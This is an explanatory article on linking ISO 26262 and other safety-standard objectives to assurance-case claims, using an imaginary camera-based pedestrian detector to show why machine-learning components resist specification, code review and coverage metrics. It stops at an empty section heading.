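# Tracing safety-standard objectives to assurance-case claims for machine-learning components

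## What do safety standards ask for, and what does an assurance case claim?

A safety standard is a published set of requirements for organisations whose products could hurt people. The main one for electronics and software in road vehicles is ISO 26262, a series from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system has a stated property. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. A carmaker that follows ISO 26262 has to produce a safety case, and much of the work is recording how the standard's clauses relate to the claims in the argument. This is harder when part of the system learns its behaviour from data.

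A camera-based pedestrian detector is one example. The camera sits behind the windscreen, software detects people in each image, and the car brakes by itself if someone is in its path and the driver has not reacted. The part that detects people is a machine-learning (ML) component, meaning that its behaviour comes from a model that developers trained on data. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for a real component of this kind, but a much simpler, imaginary example is enough to show the parts of a safety case.

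Developers usually build such a detector by supervised learning, using images in which people have marked the pedestrians. The model is a function f with many adjustable numbers, its weights w. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, (1/n) Σ L(f_w(x_i), y_i), over n images x_i with labels y_i, where the loss L grows as the model's output departs from the label. Developers keep some labelled images out of training. They use one part of these, the validation set, to choose between versions of the model, and another, the test set, to measure how often the final detector misses a person and how often it reports one who is not there. A stricter threshold for reporting a person gives fewer false alarms but more misses. The separate test set matters because a model can overfit, which *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes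 as capturing details incidental to the training set. Even with a separate test set, the score predicts performance on the road only to the extent that the test images resemble what the camera will see there.

### From a hazard to a software requirement

Work under ISO 26262 starts with the system rather than its software. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) has developers define the system, identify its hazards, classify the hazardous events, set safety goals and then write a functional safety concept. A hazard becomes a hazardous event when analysts place it in a driving situation. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights that go out on a dark, winding country road. For the detector, one such event is the car braking hard for no reason on a motorway with a lorry close behind. Analysts rate the event on the severity of the injuries, how often the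 situation arises (exposure) and whether the people involved can still avert harm (controllability). They rate failing to brake for a person separately, because it is a different event.

The ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) defines it as one of four levels, from A (the least stringent) to D, that determine which requirements and safety measures apply. Below A is "QM", for quality management, which is not an ASIL and requires no special safety work. For software, the ASIL determines how rigorous development must be. It does not set a permitted failure rate, and nobody has to measure the resulting error rate. The working principle, as Salay and Czarnecki reconstruct it, is that developing software with adequate rigour reduces the remaining risk from its failures to an acceptable level.

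The ASIL attaches first to a safety goal, the top-level requirement that answers the hazard, and the requirements derived from that goal inherit it. The software vendor itemis uses "avoid unintended braking" at ASIL D as its sample goal in the glossary entry *safety case*. For the imaginary detector, the chain down from such a goal might run like this:

- Safety goal: the car does not brake by itself when no collision threatens.
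- Functional safety requirement: the braking function acts only on a confirmed obstacle in the car's path.
- Technical safety requirement: the camera unit reports a pedestrian to the brake controller only after it has found the same person in several successive images.
- Software safety requirement: the tracking software discards any detection that lasts for fewer than five images.

At each step, engineers verify the new requirement against the one above it, and later they test the built software against the requirements. This chain covers ordinary code behind the neural network. A matching requirement for the network's own task, such as recognising a pedestrian, is much harder to write.

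Engineers can sometimes give a requirement a lower ASIL than the safety goal it comes from, which ISO 26262 calls ASIL decomposition. For example, if a radar and the camera must both confirm an obstacle before the car brakes, and the two are sufficiently independent, the redundant requirements on each can have a lower ASIL. The reviews and audits still follow the safety goal's ASIL.

### What a clause contains

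Part 6 of the series, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*, covers software. The current edition dates from December 2018 and is due for revision. Its clauses share a common layout, and Clause 5 is a short example. It opens with two objectives, which are what the clause is meant to achieve: a suitable and consistent software development process, and a suitable development environment. The requirements come next. One lists what developers must consider when they choose a programming language, such as whether it has an unambiguous definition. Another requires them to write coding guidelines for whatever the language itself does not address, and refers to a table of nine topics for those guidelines. The clause ends with its work product, the document that the activity must produce, which here is a description of the development environment.

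The ASIL has its effect in tables of this kind. Most list methods and rate each one at each level as highly recommended ("++"), recommended ("+"), or having no recommendation for or against it ("o"). In the table of guideline topics, low complexity is rated "++" at every level. Defensive implementation, such as checking that a divisor is not zero, is rated "+" at A and B and "++" at C and D. Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 software methods in Part 6, in a report published a few months before the standard's current edition.

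The tables give developers some choice of methods. Where a table offers alternatives, marked 1a, 1b and so on, ISO requires an appropriate combination and a rationale that the combination meets the requirement. Developers may also use a method that is not in the table if they can justify it. The requirements themselves are stricter. Anyone who claims compliance must meet every one, unless formal tailoring shows that it does not apply or a reviewed rationale shows that the gap is acceptable. Compliance therefore already involves small arguments, many of them about whether an activity achieved the clause's purpose. The 2018 edition made this more explicit. The main changes listed in its foreword include more detailed objectives and reviews focused on those objectives.

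### Claims, evidence and what surrounds them

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Systems and software assurance — Part 2* (2022) defines an assurance case as an auditable artifact that gives a convincing and sound argument for a claim, based on tangible evidence and only within a stated context. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Other claims may support it, but the chain of support eventually has to reach evidence.

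Many safety engineers draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York originated in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains its definition. In SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a rectangle holds a claim, called a "goal", and a circle holds a reference to an item of evidence, called a "solution". A GSN goal is easily confused with a safety goal in ISO 26262, which is a requirement rather than a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which describes the reasoning from a claim to the claims beneath it. Other shapes hold context, justifications and assumptions, which are statements deliberately left without support. A line with a solid arrowhead means "supported by", and a line with a hollow one means "in context of". The standard forbids loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself.

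Five elements are enough for a small argument about the detector:

- Claim G1: the pedestrian detector does not cause unintended emergency braking.
- Context C1: the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions in which the system is designed to work, here city streets in daylight at up to 60 km/h.
- Assumption A1: the camera is mounted and calibrated as its specification requires.
- Claim G2: within the ODD, false detections that last for five images or more are rarer than a stated limit.
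- Evidence Sn1: the report of a test on recorded drives that developers kept out of training.

C1 and A1 attach to G1 and apply to everything beneath it. G2 supports G1, and Sn1 supports G2. Anyone who draws the diagram this way is asserting that the test report is enough to establish G2 and that G2 is enough to establish G1. Either assertion may be false, and SCSC states plainly that using the notation does not establish the truth of the argument. The diagram does help a critic see which steps to challenge. ISO/IEC/IEEE list three places where uncertainty can enter, and all three apply here. The step from G2 to G1 may be invalid, perhaps because the limit is too generous. The context may not match the streets where people will drive the car. The evidence may be weak, if the recorded drives all come from one sunny month.

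### Traceability links

A traceability link records that one item supports another, and why. Without the reason, it is only a cross-reference, and a reader cannot tell whether the link still holds after something changes.

Links from a requirement to a lower-level requirement are the most familiar. The one between "several successive images" and "fewer than five images" in the chain above needs a reason for the number five, such as an analysis of how long false detections tend to last. A link from a claim to evidence, such as the one between G2 and the test report, needs an explanation of why the test measured the quantity in the claim, under the conditions in the context, on enough data. A link from a clause to a claim connects the standard to the argument. For example, one objective of Clause 6 in ISO's Part 6 is to verify that the software safety requirements are consistent with the technical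 safety concept, which is the system-level design for safety. The matching claim would be that the detector's software safety requirements are consistent with that concept, and the recorded reason would explain why the objective is met for this product if the claim is true.

Links between a standard and a safety case also help when a design changes. In the workshop proceedings *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (ed. Antoniol, Cleland-Huang et al., 2017), Sahar Kokaly of General Motors describes work on predicting which parts of a safety case a design change will affect. Kokaly reports that the prediction becomes more precise when engineers know how the ASILs on the claims relate to the work products that the standard calls for as evidence.

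### Conformance and safety

Two kinds of argument are easy to confuse because they draw on many of the same documents. A conformance argument supports the claim that a development project has met the requirements of a standard. For the detector, the top claim might be "the tracking software meets the requirements of Part 6 for ASIL D", with work products, rationales and review records as evidence. A safety argument supports the claim that the risk from the system itself is acceptable. G1 belongs to a safety argument, and its evidence has to be about how the detector behaves.

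GSN does not favour either route. Graydon, discussing context in the notation, reproduces an example whose top claim is compliance with all applicable safety standards. A claim of conformance also needs an argument. Graydon, Habli and colleagues (2012), in *Arguing Conformance*, give three reasons why the meaning of conformance is uncertain: developers must interpret the requirements for their own application, standards deliberately leave options open, and some standards set out only high-level principles. They propose that developers write down the conformance argument so that an assessor can examine the interpretation along with the documents.

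A safety case under ISO 26262 concerns both the safety of the product and the process used to develop it. The standard's vocabulary, as reproduced in the online glossary *ISO 26262 용어*, defines a safety case as an argument that functional safety is achieved, with the work products of development as evidence. Salay and Czarnecki describe it as an argument that the steps of the safety lifecycle "have been followed with adequate rigor", but add that it must also show that the set of hazards and requirements is adequately complete. How the software behaves has to be inferred from how people worked, and in *Software safety*, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) describe the gap between the two as large. They propose an explicit argument about the product that shows how the evidence gives assurance in proportion to the integrity the software needs.

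### Hazards without a malfunction

A detector can also cause harm when everything in it works as its designers intended. ISO 26262 does not cover that case, because Part 6 excludes nominal performance from its scope. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), does. It addresses functional insufficiencies, which are limitations of the specification or performance that can lead to hazardous behaviour when activated by a triggering condition, a particular feature of the driving scenario. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. For the pedestrian detector, a memory fault that corrupts a detection falls under ISO 26262, while a false detection triggered by a life-size picture of a person on the back of a bus falls under ISO 21448, even if the car brakes in the same way. ISO concedes that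 one could call such insufficiencies systematic faults, but keeps them separate because the measures against them differ. The introduction to ISO 21448 names machine learning as a technology to which these causes of hazardous behaviour are relevant, and its table of responsibilities assigns the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to that standard. A later document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in road vehicles.

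### Who reads the links

An assessor is usually the first outsider to follow the links. ISO distinguishes three examinations. A confirmation review checks whether a work product is sufficient and convincing evidence of its contribution to functional safety. An audit examines the process, and an assessment examines whether the system or one of its elements achieves the objectives of ISO 26262. If a test report has no recorded reason for its relevance, the assessor can send it back, which may delay the release.

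Regulators decide whether a vehicle may go on the road, and under what conditions. They may need a different assurance case from the one the developers use, and ISO/IEC/IEEE note that the two can differ even for the same system. An approval authority can also set the top-level claim, and the developer then has to link existing evidence to a claim the authority worded.

The customer is often a carmaker that buys the camera unit from a supplier. The carmaker has to decide whether to accept the unit and whether the supplier's argument still holds in its own car, which depends largely on context and assumptions. If the carmaker mounts the camera lower than the specification allows, it violates assumption A1, and the supplier's test report no longer supports the claim about braking, however good the results.

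## How are a standard's objectives linked to claims for conventional software?

A supplier can give a carmaker a certificate that its software complies with a standard. As Graydon, Habli and colleagues observe, the certificate is evidence that the software meets every requirement in some way, but it does not show how. A carmaker that wants to use the software in a different vehicle needs to know how, and so does an assessor who suspects that the supplier has misread a requirement. Researchers have developed several ways to document how software meets a standard's requirements, all for software that people write as code.

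### Building a conformance argument

Developers can satisfy a requirement as written without achieving its purpose. IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives, requires readable source code and a review of every module. Graydon, Habli and colleagues consider a team that reviews every module but looks only for incorrect code, so the code may still be unreadable. Other requirements are so general that their meaning depends on the product. CAP 670 SW01, a British standard for air traffic services, forbids other software from interfering with safety-related software. Two programs that compete for the processor's fast memory slow each other down. That counts as interference if the safety requirements limit how long a calculation may take, but otherwise it need not.

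To write a conformance argument, developers have to state how they interpret the standard's requirements. The top claim is that the product conforms to the standard, and it is supported by one claim for each requirement. Developers then work out what must be true of their own project for each claim to hold, and continue until they reach evidence. For example, the readability requirement might lead to claims that the review procedure told reviewers to consider readability, that skilled reviewers followed it, and that developers rewrote the code the reviewers flagged. If the procedure never mentions readability, an assessor can see at once which claim fails.

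The same researchers give an example from aviation. One objective of DO-178B, an earlier edition of the main standard for airborne software, is that the source code is accurate and consistent. Their argument lists conditions that would violate the objective, including arithmetic overflow, uninitialised variables and floating-point exceptions, which are errors in calculations with fractional numbers. The researchers attribute these exceptions to two causes, division by zero and results outside the range of the variable that stores them, and cite a formal analysis to rule out both. An ordinary compliance table would list the analysis report next to the objective without showing that the report covers only one of several conditions.

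Auditors from American and European certification authorities found that the argument helped them understand the evidence. The researchers also expect assessments to become more repeatable, because the argument breaks large judgements into smaller ones. For example, assessors may disagree about whether a test plan is "adequate", but they have less to disagree about if the claim is only that the plan can find defects in the code's branches and loops. This expectation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure whether assessors agreed more often.

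### What DO-178C leaves unstated

A conformance argument starts from the requirements and assumes they are the right ones. Working at NASA for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Holloway and Graydon (2018) examined that assumption for DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B. In *Explicate ’78*, they tried to reconstruct the argument that would explain why software that meets the objectives is acceptable. DO-178C has five software levels, from A (most critical) to E (no objectives), based on the worst effect a software anomaly could have on the aircraft.

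They kept to the standard's wording, speculated as little as possible, and finished describing the argument before judging it. The activities that DO-178C describes are almost absent from the result, because applicants may propose others. The claims come from the objectives. At Level D, the main argument looks like this:

- Top claim: the software does its intended job and is acceptably safe for Level D.
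- Subclaim 1: the high-level software requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements allocated to software. Three objectives support it: the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and are traceable to them. The evidence for all three is the record of verification results.
- Subclaim 2: the executable code is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements. Five objectives support it, among them that the code complies with those requirements and is compatible with the target computer.

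Objectives about process go into a separate confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust the main one. It covers planning, checks on the verification itself, version control, quality assurance and dealings with the certification authority. The objectives that Level A adds to those of Level B, such as more independent verification and more thorough test coverage, all belong to the confidence argument.

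Writing out the argument exposed a step from correctness to safety that the standard leaves implicit. The top claim is about safety, but both subclaims are about correctness, and software can correctly implement a dangerous requirement. The step is sound only if a separate safety process has already put everything necessary for safety into the system requirements. Developers must also send any new requirements they introduce back to that process. Holloway and Graydon record this dependence as an assumption and remark that some critics of DO-178C seem unaware of it.

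Holloway and Graydon could not fill another gap, because neither DO-178C nor its supporting document explains why three properties of the high-level requirements are enough at Level D when Level C adds three more, including verifiability. Many steps in their reconstruction therefore rest only on the statement that meeting these objectives is sufficient for this level. They could have invented better reasons, but they doubted that anyone would accept them. The committee that wrote DO-178C had tried to produce a full rationale. Its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed much less on why, and least on which level each belonged to. Holloway and Graydon suspect that the missing reasons help explain why different assessors demand different things.

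Their reconstruction is one of several possible. The aviation authority's former chief scientist for software reviewed early versions, and nobody at two public presentations strongly doubted that it was faithful to the standard. The researchers find the upper levels of the argument reasonable, but think that whether the lower levels are good enough can be judged only for an actual product, with its documents available.

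### Deriving a template from ISO 26262

*Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262* describes eight principles for deriving a template from the standard's 2011 edition. Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues, from McMaster University and a Toyota research centre, intended the template for engineers to use before they build a product. It is an assurance case for a whole product family, with optional branches for product variants, and it specifies what kind of evidence each claim needs and what the evidence must show.

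The "Flip-It" principle turns each step in a process into a claim about its result, then reverses the order, because each step uses the results of the one before. In Part 3 of that edition, developers define the item (the system under consideration), initiate the safety lifecycle, analyse the hazards and write the functional safety concept. "Hazard analysis and risk assessment", for example, becomes the claim that the safety goals are verified. The claim that the functional safety concept is verified goes at the top. The claim about safety goals supports it, a claim about the safety plan supports that one, and a claim about the item definition comes last. For the pedestrian detector, the claim that the braking concept is verified would rest on the claim that the safety goal "the car does not brake by itself when no collision threatens" is verified.

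Chowdhury and colleagues could apply Flip-It to 218 of the 349 requirements in Parts 2 to 7. When a claim depends on several others at once, they place those claims side by side beneath it. For instance, the claim that the ASIL is correct depends on correct estimates of severity, exposure and controllability. This structure fits 192 of the 519 requirements in Parts 2 to 9.

Flip-It is useful for getting a first draft, but it reverses the order of work, and an input to a task is not necessarily a reason to believe the output. Nobody should trust a concept built on the wrong safety goals, but a concept can still be bad when the goals are right. Chowdhury and colleagues write that the claim about the concept depends "solely" on the claim about the goals, which is too strong unless the template also calls for evidence about the concept itself.

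Their other principles supply some of that evidence. One uses the properties that ISO 26262 requires of a document as acceptance criteria. Another applies to claims of completeness, such as the claim that all hazards have a mitigation. Such a claim means little if the analysts overlooked a hazard, so the template also requires claims that the search was thorough, that its results make further hazards unlikely, and that the people who did it were competent. The standard's text alone would not have produced all of these claims. Those about expertise come from the team's experience of other assurance cases.

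### Adding reasons that belong to the product

Complete tracing can look like a safety argument. While ISO 26262 was still a working draft, Ridderhof, Gross and Doerr (2007), in *Establishing Evidence for Safety Cases in Automotive Systems*, built part of a safety case for a truck's emergency brake. Write H for the set of hazards, G for the safety goals and R for the safety requirements. Their rules for the links between these sets are:

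- ∀h ∈ H ∃g ∈ G and ∀g ∈ G ∃h ∈ H: every hazard has a linked safety goal, and every safety goal a linked hazard.
- ∀g ∈ G ∃r ∈ R and ∀r ∈ R ∃g ∈ G: every safety goal has a linked safety requirement, and every safety requirement a linked goal.

The forward rules catch hazards that nobody has dealt with, and the backward rules catch requirements that have no origin. Tables of links serve as evidence. Because the rules test only whether a link exists, they do not support Ridderhof and colleagues' argument that the system is safe if the process is safe and developers can trace everything relevant to safety from its origin to its realisation. For example, developers of the pedestrian detector could link the goal of no needless braking to a requirement to discard detections that last for less than one image. This requirement would pass all four rules but do nothing, because every detection lasts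 for at least one image.

*Safety Cases and Their Role in ISO 26262 Functional Safety Assessment* (Birch, Rivett and colleagues, 2013), written mostly by engineers from the car industry, describes what happens when a project stops at such tables. The carmaker receives a long list of requirements and documents, and then has to ask the engineers why the requirements should make the car safe, because the reasons are often unwritten. The paper sets out the argument common to all systems that comply with ISO 26262. This argument follows the chain of requirements down from the safety goals. Writing out that common structure adds little by itself, so most of the effort should go into the steps between levels, where the reasons differ from one product to the next.

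Birch and colleagues' case study is an electric car that might accelerate by itself while manoeuvring slowly among pedestrians, an event they rate ASIL B. Their safety goal limits unintended acceleration instead of forbidding it. Acceleration must not exceed what the driver asked for by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than one second. An error at that limit would add 1.5 m/s, or about 5 km/h, to the car's speed and carry it an extra 0.75 m in that second. They argue that the driver can then still stop before hitting anyone, so the remaining risk would no longer merit an ASIL. Because they recorded this reasoning, a reader can see why they chose the limit and can dispute it by asking how close the pedestrians are or how fast drivers react.

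The next step needs its own justification. The design compares two independent pedal sensors, checks the requested motor torque against the pedal position, and checks the power supplied to the motor against the torque request. When a check fails, the system limits the torque. For this to achieve the safety goal, excessive torque must be the only way the system can violate the goal, the checks must catch every relevant fault in time, and the limit must be low enough. No clause of ISO 26262 could contain these claims, because they are about one car.

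A software team can also combine the two kinds of argument in its own part of the safety case. Hocking, Knight and colleagues (2014), in *Arguing Software Compliance with ISO 26262*, structure a software assurance case that complies with the standard and explicitly argues that the software meets suitable dependability goals. The result fits into the safety case for the whole system, which suits a supplier that delivers only software. Birch and colleagues start from the vehicle and its hazards, which makes it easier to see whether the software's goals are right, but their worked example stops above the software level. They report that the same structure can be repeated at lower levels and that the carmaker and supplier can divide the argument.

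### One clause, four claims

Reviewers who apply the consistency objective of Part 6, Clause 6, to the imaginary detector have to compare its five-image rule, which discards any shorter detection, with the technical requirement for "several successive images". They can conclude that five counts as "several" and record that the rule meets the objective. They would have reached the same conclusion about three images, or twenty. The choice of five needs support from elsewhere:

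| The link starts from | Claim | Evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 6, Clause 6: consistency with the technical safety concept | R1: the five-image rule is consistent with the technical requirement | Requirements specification and review report | Reviewers compared the two requirements |
| Part 8, Clause 6: characteristics of safety requirements | R2: the rule is unambiguous and verifiable | The same specification and report | The review checklist covers both properties |
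| Safety goal: no braking without a threat | R3: false detections rarely last for five images | Analysis of recorded drives | The drives represent the conditions of use |
| Safety goal: brake for a person in the car's path | R4: waiting for five images leaves enough time to brake | Timing analysis and braking tests | The tests include the delay |

The five-image delay in R4 lasts a sixth of a second at 30 images a second, and a car travelling at 60 km/h covers about 2.8 metres in that time. R4 protects the driver behind from needless braking, but the delay leaves less distance to stop for a pedestrian.

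A single item can link to several others. One review report supports claims from two clauses, and one software requirement affects two safety goals. Clause 6 also applies to every other software safety requirement, so it leads to many more claims than R1. Such overlap is probably common, since Chowdhury and colleagues report 519 requirements and 118 work products for ISO 26262, an average of more than four requirements per work product. If the developers later change five images to eight, they can probably deal with R1 and R2 in a short review. R3 becomes easier to support, but R4 needs new braking tests.

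Even a careful method can link a claim to the wrong document. To illustrate their acceptance criteria, Chowdhury and colleagues use a claim that the software safety requirements pass a quality review. As evidence, they attach the specification of the technical safety requirements, which are one level above the software requirements, and a review of that specification's quality. This may just be an error in a diagram. But a review at that level would miss an ambiguity in the five-image rule, and an automatic check for missing links would not detect the mismatch.

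### Testing a standard's own argument

Developers can meet every requirement of a standard and still lack good reason to believe the top claim, because the standard didn't require the necessary evidence. In *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, Graydon and Kelly (2013) devised a method for finding such gaps and tried it on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of information technology products.

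The analyst first writes down the claim that users of the standard want conformance to support. For the Common Criteria, this claim was that the product correctly implements countermeasures sufficient to minimise the risk to assets. The analyst then turns the standard's requirements into lower claims and evidence, and its stated objectives into the claims in between. If the text is vague or skips a step, the argument must do the same. The analyst then criticises the argument, looking for hidden assumptions, fallacies, and useful evidence that the standard could reasonably have required but did not. Finally, the analyst rereads the text to check whether each problem lies in the standard or only in the reconstruction, a step called issue sentencing.

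Criticism produced 173 issues, and sentencing removed 52. Of the remaining 121, 60 concerned missing or inadequate evidence, 28 concerned misleading or inadequate explanations of what the evidence was for, and 33 were other problems, mostly vague wording.

The Common Criteria has some surprising gaps in the evidence it requires. At the higher assurance levels, it requires tests of every module that provides security functions, but it never requires developers to measure how much of each module's code those tests execute. It also requires "well-defined" development tools, meaning tools with clear and complete descriptions, but a well-documented compiler can still produce faulty code. Some objectives are poorly explained. For example, one stated objective is "exhaustive" testing, but the requirement under it explicitly demands less. Other requirements are vague. Analysts must look for vulnerabilities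 in a "focused" way at one level and a "methodical" way at higher ones, and the standard defines neither word.

The number 121 deserves little weight, because one analyst did the work over several weeks, by his own account without particular expertise in security, and many of the issues depend on his judgement of what evidence would be worth its cost. He also left out the companion document on how evaluators should apply the standard. Graydon and Kelly did not compare their method directly with ordinary expert review, but they showed that gaps like the missing code coverage had remained after several rounds of review and revision. With such a gap, developers can complete every link between clauses and claims, and the step to the top claim will still be weak.

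### What the techniques assume

All of these techniques need a specification. In the reconstruction of DO-178C, each level of requirements refines the one above it, and "correct" means that the code does what the requirements describe. This works well for the five-image rule, because a tester can feed in a detection that lasts for four images and know that the software must discard it. Without a written requirement, the tester has no expected result to compare with the actual one, and the argument has nothing to refine.

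Much of the evidence also depends on code that people can read and analyse. Reviewers judge whether a module is understandable, test tools report which statements have never run, and formal analysis can rule out a division by zero because the division appears at a known place in the program. These methods support a safety claim only to the extent that people can understand the program's behaviour from its text.

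Someone also has to know why a recommended method helps. The reason is easy to give for defensive implementation, since code that checks its divisor first will not fail by dividing by zero. But the committee that wrote DO-178C could not agree on a reason for many of its objectives. Developers can still link such an objective to a claim, but they can justify the link only by saying that the standard requires it.

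## Why is ISO 26262 hard to link to claims about a learned function?

Developers can specify the five-image rule in one sentence and a reviewer can read the code that applies it, but neither is possible for the neural network that supplies the detections. Salay and Czarnecki treat the lack of a specification and the lack of interpretability as the two main obstacles to using ISO 26262 for machine learning. Other obstacles are that many of the standard's recommended methods concern code, every trained model makes some errors, and the standard leaves out harm that occurs while everything is working as designed. Researchers described these obstacles between 2017 and 2019, and each one breaks a particular link between the standard and the safety case.

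### No complete specification

Salay and Czarnecki call a specification complete if it allows exactly one output for every legal input. The five-image rule is complete in this sense. The network's input is a grid of pixel values, and nobody can state which grids show a pedestrian. A definition such as "a standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs" leaves out a person in a wheelchair. It also requires defining a leg and a torso in terms of pixels, which is no easier. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

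Developers use examples instead of a specification, but a training set is a poor substitute. A specification applies to every possible input, including those nobody has thought of, while a training set contains only the images somebody collected. Dangerous situations are often rare, so it may contain few of them. Training also doesn't verify the model, because it adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels, and a good fit shows only that training worked.

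Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that a high-level requirement to "identify pedestrians" is abstract but can still be complete. Developers can trace it up to a hazard, but they cannot trace it down to a more detailed requirement because none exists. The safety case needs a claim that the network correctly implements the high-level requirement, and for ordinary software the evidence would be a comparison with the more detailed one. Aviation standards also assume complete specifications, so developers of aircraft software have the same difficulty.

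Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, describe a wider problem that they call the semantic gap. This is the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification says. They trace it to three causes:

- The environment is too complex and changeable to describe in full. In a city, new kinds of vehicle appear, and people may cross the road differently once they are used to automated cars.
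- The system is itself complex and hard to predict, and its view of its surroundings is incomplete.
- The system takes over decisions that people used to make, including some that call for ethical judgement.

The third cause matters a great deal for a driverless shuttle, whose developers must specify what it should do even when no safe option remains. It matters less for the imaginary detector, because a person is still driving.

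Burton and colleagues argue that using machine learning to get round the gap only moves the problem. A network can learn from examples what nobody could write down, so developers no longer have to specify the behaviour in detail, but they have to show that the learned behaviour matches the intention. In their example, a network gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next image, which looks the same to a person, it gives the same object a 26% probability of being a pedestrian and a 67% probability of being a road sign.

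A drop like this would affect the argument about the detector. Suppose the network reports a person whenever the probability is above 50%, and the probability drops below that in the fourth image. The tracking software starts counting again and confirms the person in the ninth image instead of the fifth. At 30 images a second, the car brakes 0.13 seconds later, which at 60 km/h means it travels another 2.2 metres first. R4, the claim that waiting for five images leaves enough time to brake, holds only if the network detects the person in five consecutive images. The developers have no specification of the network that would let them derive this.

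Carmakers can make the safety argument easier by limiting what the system has to do. Burton and colleagues describe restricting automated driving to certain stretches of motorway or to districts with detailed maps, using machine learning only for limited functions, and checking its results against other sensors. However, the car then drives itself in fewer places, and the extra sensors cost money.

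### A model that reviewers cannot read

The 2011 edition of Part 6 recommends walk-throughs and inspections, in which people work through a program and look for mistakes. The results can support a claim that the software fulfils its safety requirements because competent reviewers understood the program. That understanding is missing for a neural network. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, note that a modern network may have hundreds of millions of weights. A reviewer can open the file and sign the inspection report, but the signature is not evidence of how the network recognises people.

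Some models are easier to interpret, such as a Bayesian network for weather forecasting, whose nodes can stand for familiar quantities like temperature. More expressive models are usually harder to interpret, but developers choose neural networks for images because they perform well.

Salay and Czarnecki argue that interpretability would help even without a specification, because every reviewer already knows what a pedestrian is and could recognise bad logic. For example, a network that has learned to rely on the stripes of a zebra crossing under a person's feet might pass every test that uses images of crossings, then miss someone who steps out between parked cars. A reviewer who could see that the network relied on the stripes would object immediately.

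Several techniques explain individual decisions, for instance with a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced the result. For safety purposes, Salay and Czarnecki accept only explanations that describe what the model actually did. Other systems learn to give the justification a person might give, such as "this is a pedestrian because it has legs". That may be easier to understand, but it is not evidence of how the network reached its decision, since the network may have used stripes in the image instead.

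### Methods defined on code

Some methods that ISO 26262 recommends do not apply to a trained model. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki counted 75 techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply to individual software units. They found that developers can use some of these 34 for machine learning, either unchanged or with adaptation, but that about 40% do not apply. One example is the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose, which helps people find mistakes in a program but has no counterpart in a set of weights. Developers could truthfully report that a model complies with this rule, but that would not support a claim about how it detects pedestrians.

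Most of the techniques that work unchanged, such as tests at the boundaries of the input range, treat the software as a black box. The standard highly recommends these techniques mostly at the lower ASILs, so they help least where the risk is greatest. Salay and colleagues also observe that the standard's bias towards conventional programming languages hinders the acceptance of functional and logic programming as well as machine learning, although the first two are mature.

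They assume in their count that developers use machine learning only for single components within an architecture designed by people. Some researchers have instead trained one network to turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Such a system has no separate pedestrian detector to which developers could assign a software safety requirement. Even if they found a part of the network that detected pedestrians, it might not be there after retraining. An end-to-end network therefore breaks the links between levels of requirements as well as those between methods and claims.

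### Full code coverage from one photograph

Structural code coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Part 6 uses it to judge whether the test cases are complete and to show that the software has no unintended functionality. The 2011 edition lists three metrics for software units:

- Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests execute.
- Branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of its decisions that the tests produce.
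- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

These metrics are useful for the tracking software. If a programmer adds a special rule for people at the edge of the image and no test uses it, coverage stays below 100%. The team then knows that some behaviour is untested and can read the code to find out which.

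In a typical layer of a neural network, each neuron j computes

y_j = max(0, Σ_i w_ij x_i + b_j),

where the x_i are the inputs, the w_ij are the weights and b_j is a constant learned in training. A program can do this with a few loops, which run in the same way for every image. One photograph therefore executes every statement. The only decision that depends on the image is whether the sum is above zero, and in a network with thousands of neurons, a single photograph will almost certainly produce both outcomes. Because that decision has only one condition, MC/DC is satisfied too.

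A photograph of an empty car park could thus give full coverage on all three metrics. It would do the same for a network with random weights, because the weights determine the network's behaviour and the metrics measure only the code that multiplies them. The assessor could tick off the requirement using the team's report of 100% coverage, but the report would not support the claim that the tests are complete, or any other claim about how the network detects people. Coverage is still worth measuring in the surrounding software, such as the code that loads images and removes duplicate detections.

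One coverage metric that researchers have devised for networks is neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image. It is harder to satisfy with one photograph than code coverage is, but it is still a weak measure. Two images could be enough to switch on each of twenty neurons at least once, even though those neurons have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible on/off combinations. An inactive neuron is also less informative than an unused branch, because the tester can rarely work out from it what kind of image is missing.

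Borg and colleagues conclude that code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing do not apply to deep networks, but Salay and Czarnecki think other metrics can achieve the same purpose. Supporting that view requires evidence that tests with higher coverage find more of the errors that matter for safety.

### A standard without an error rate

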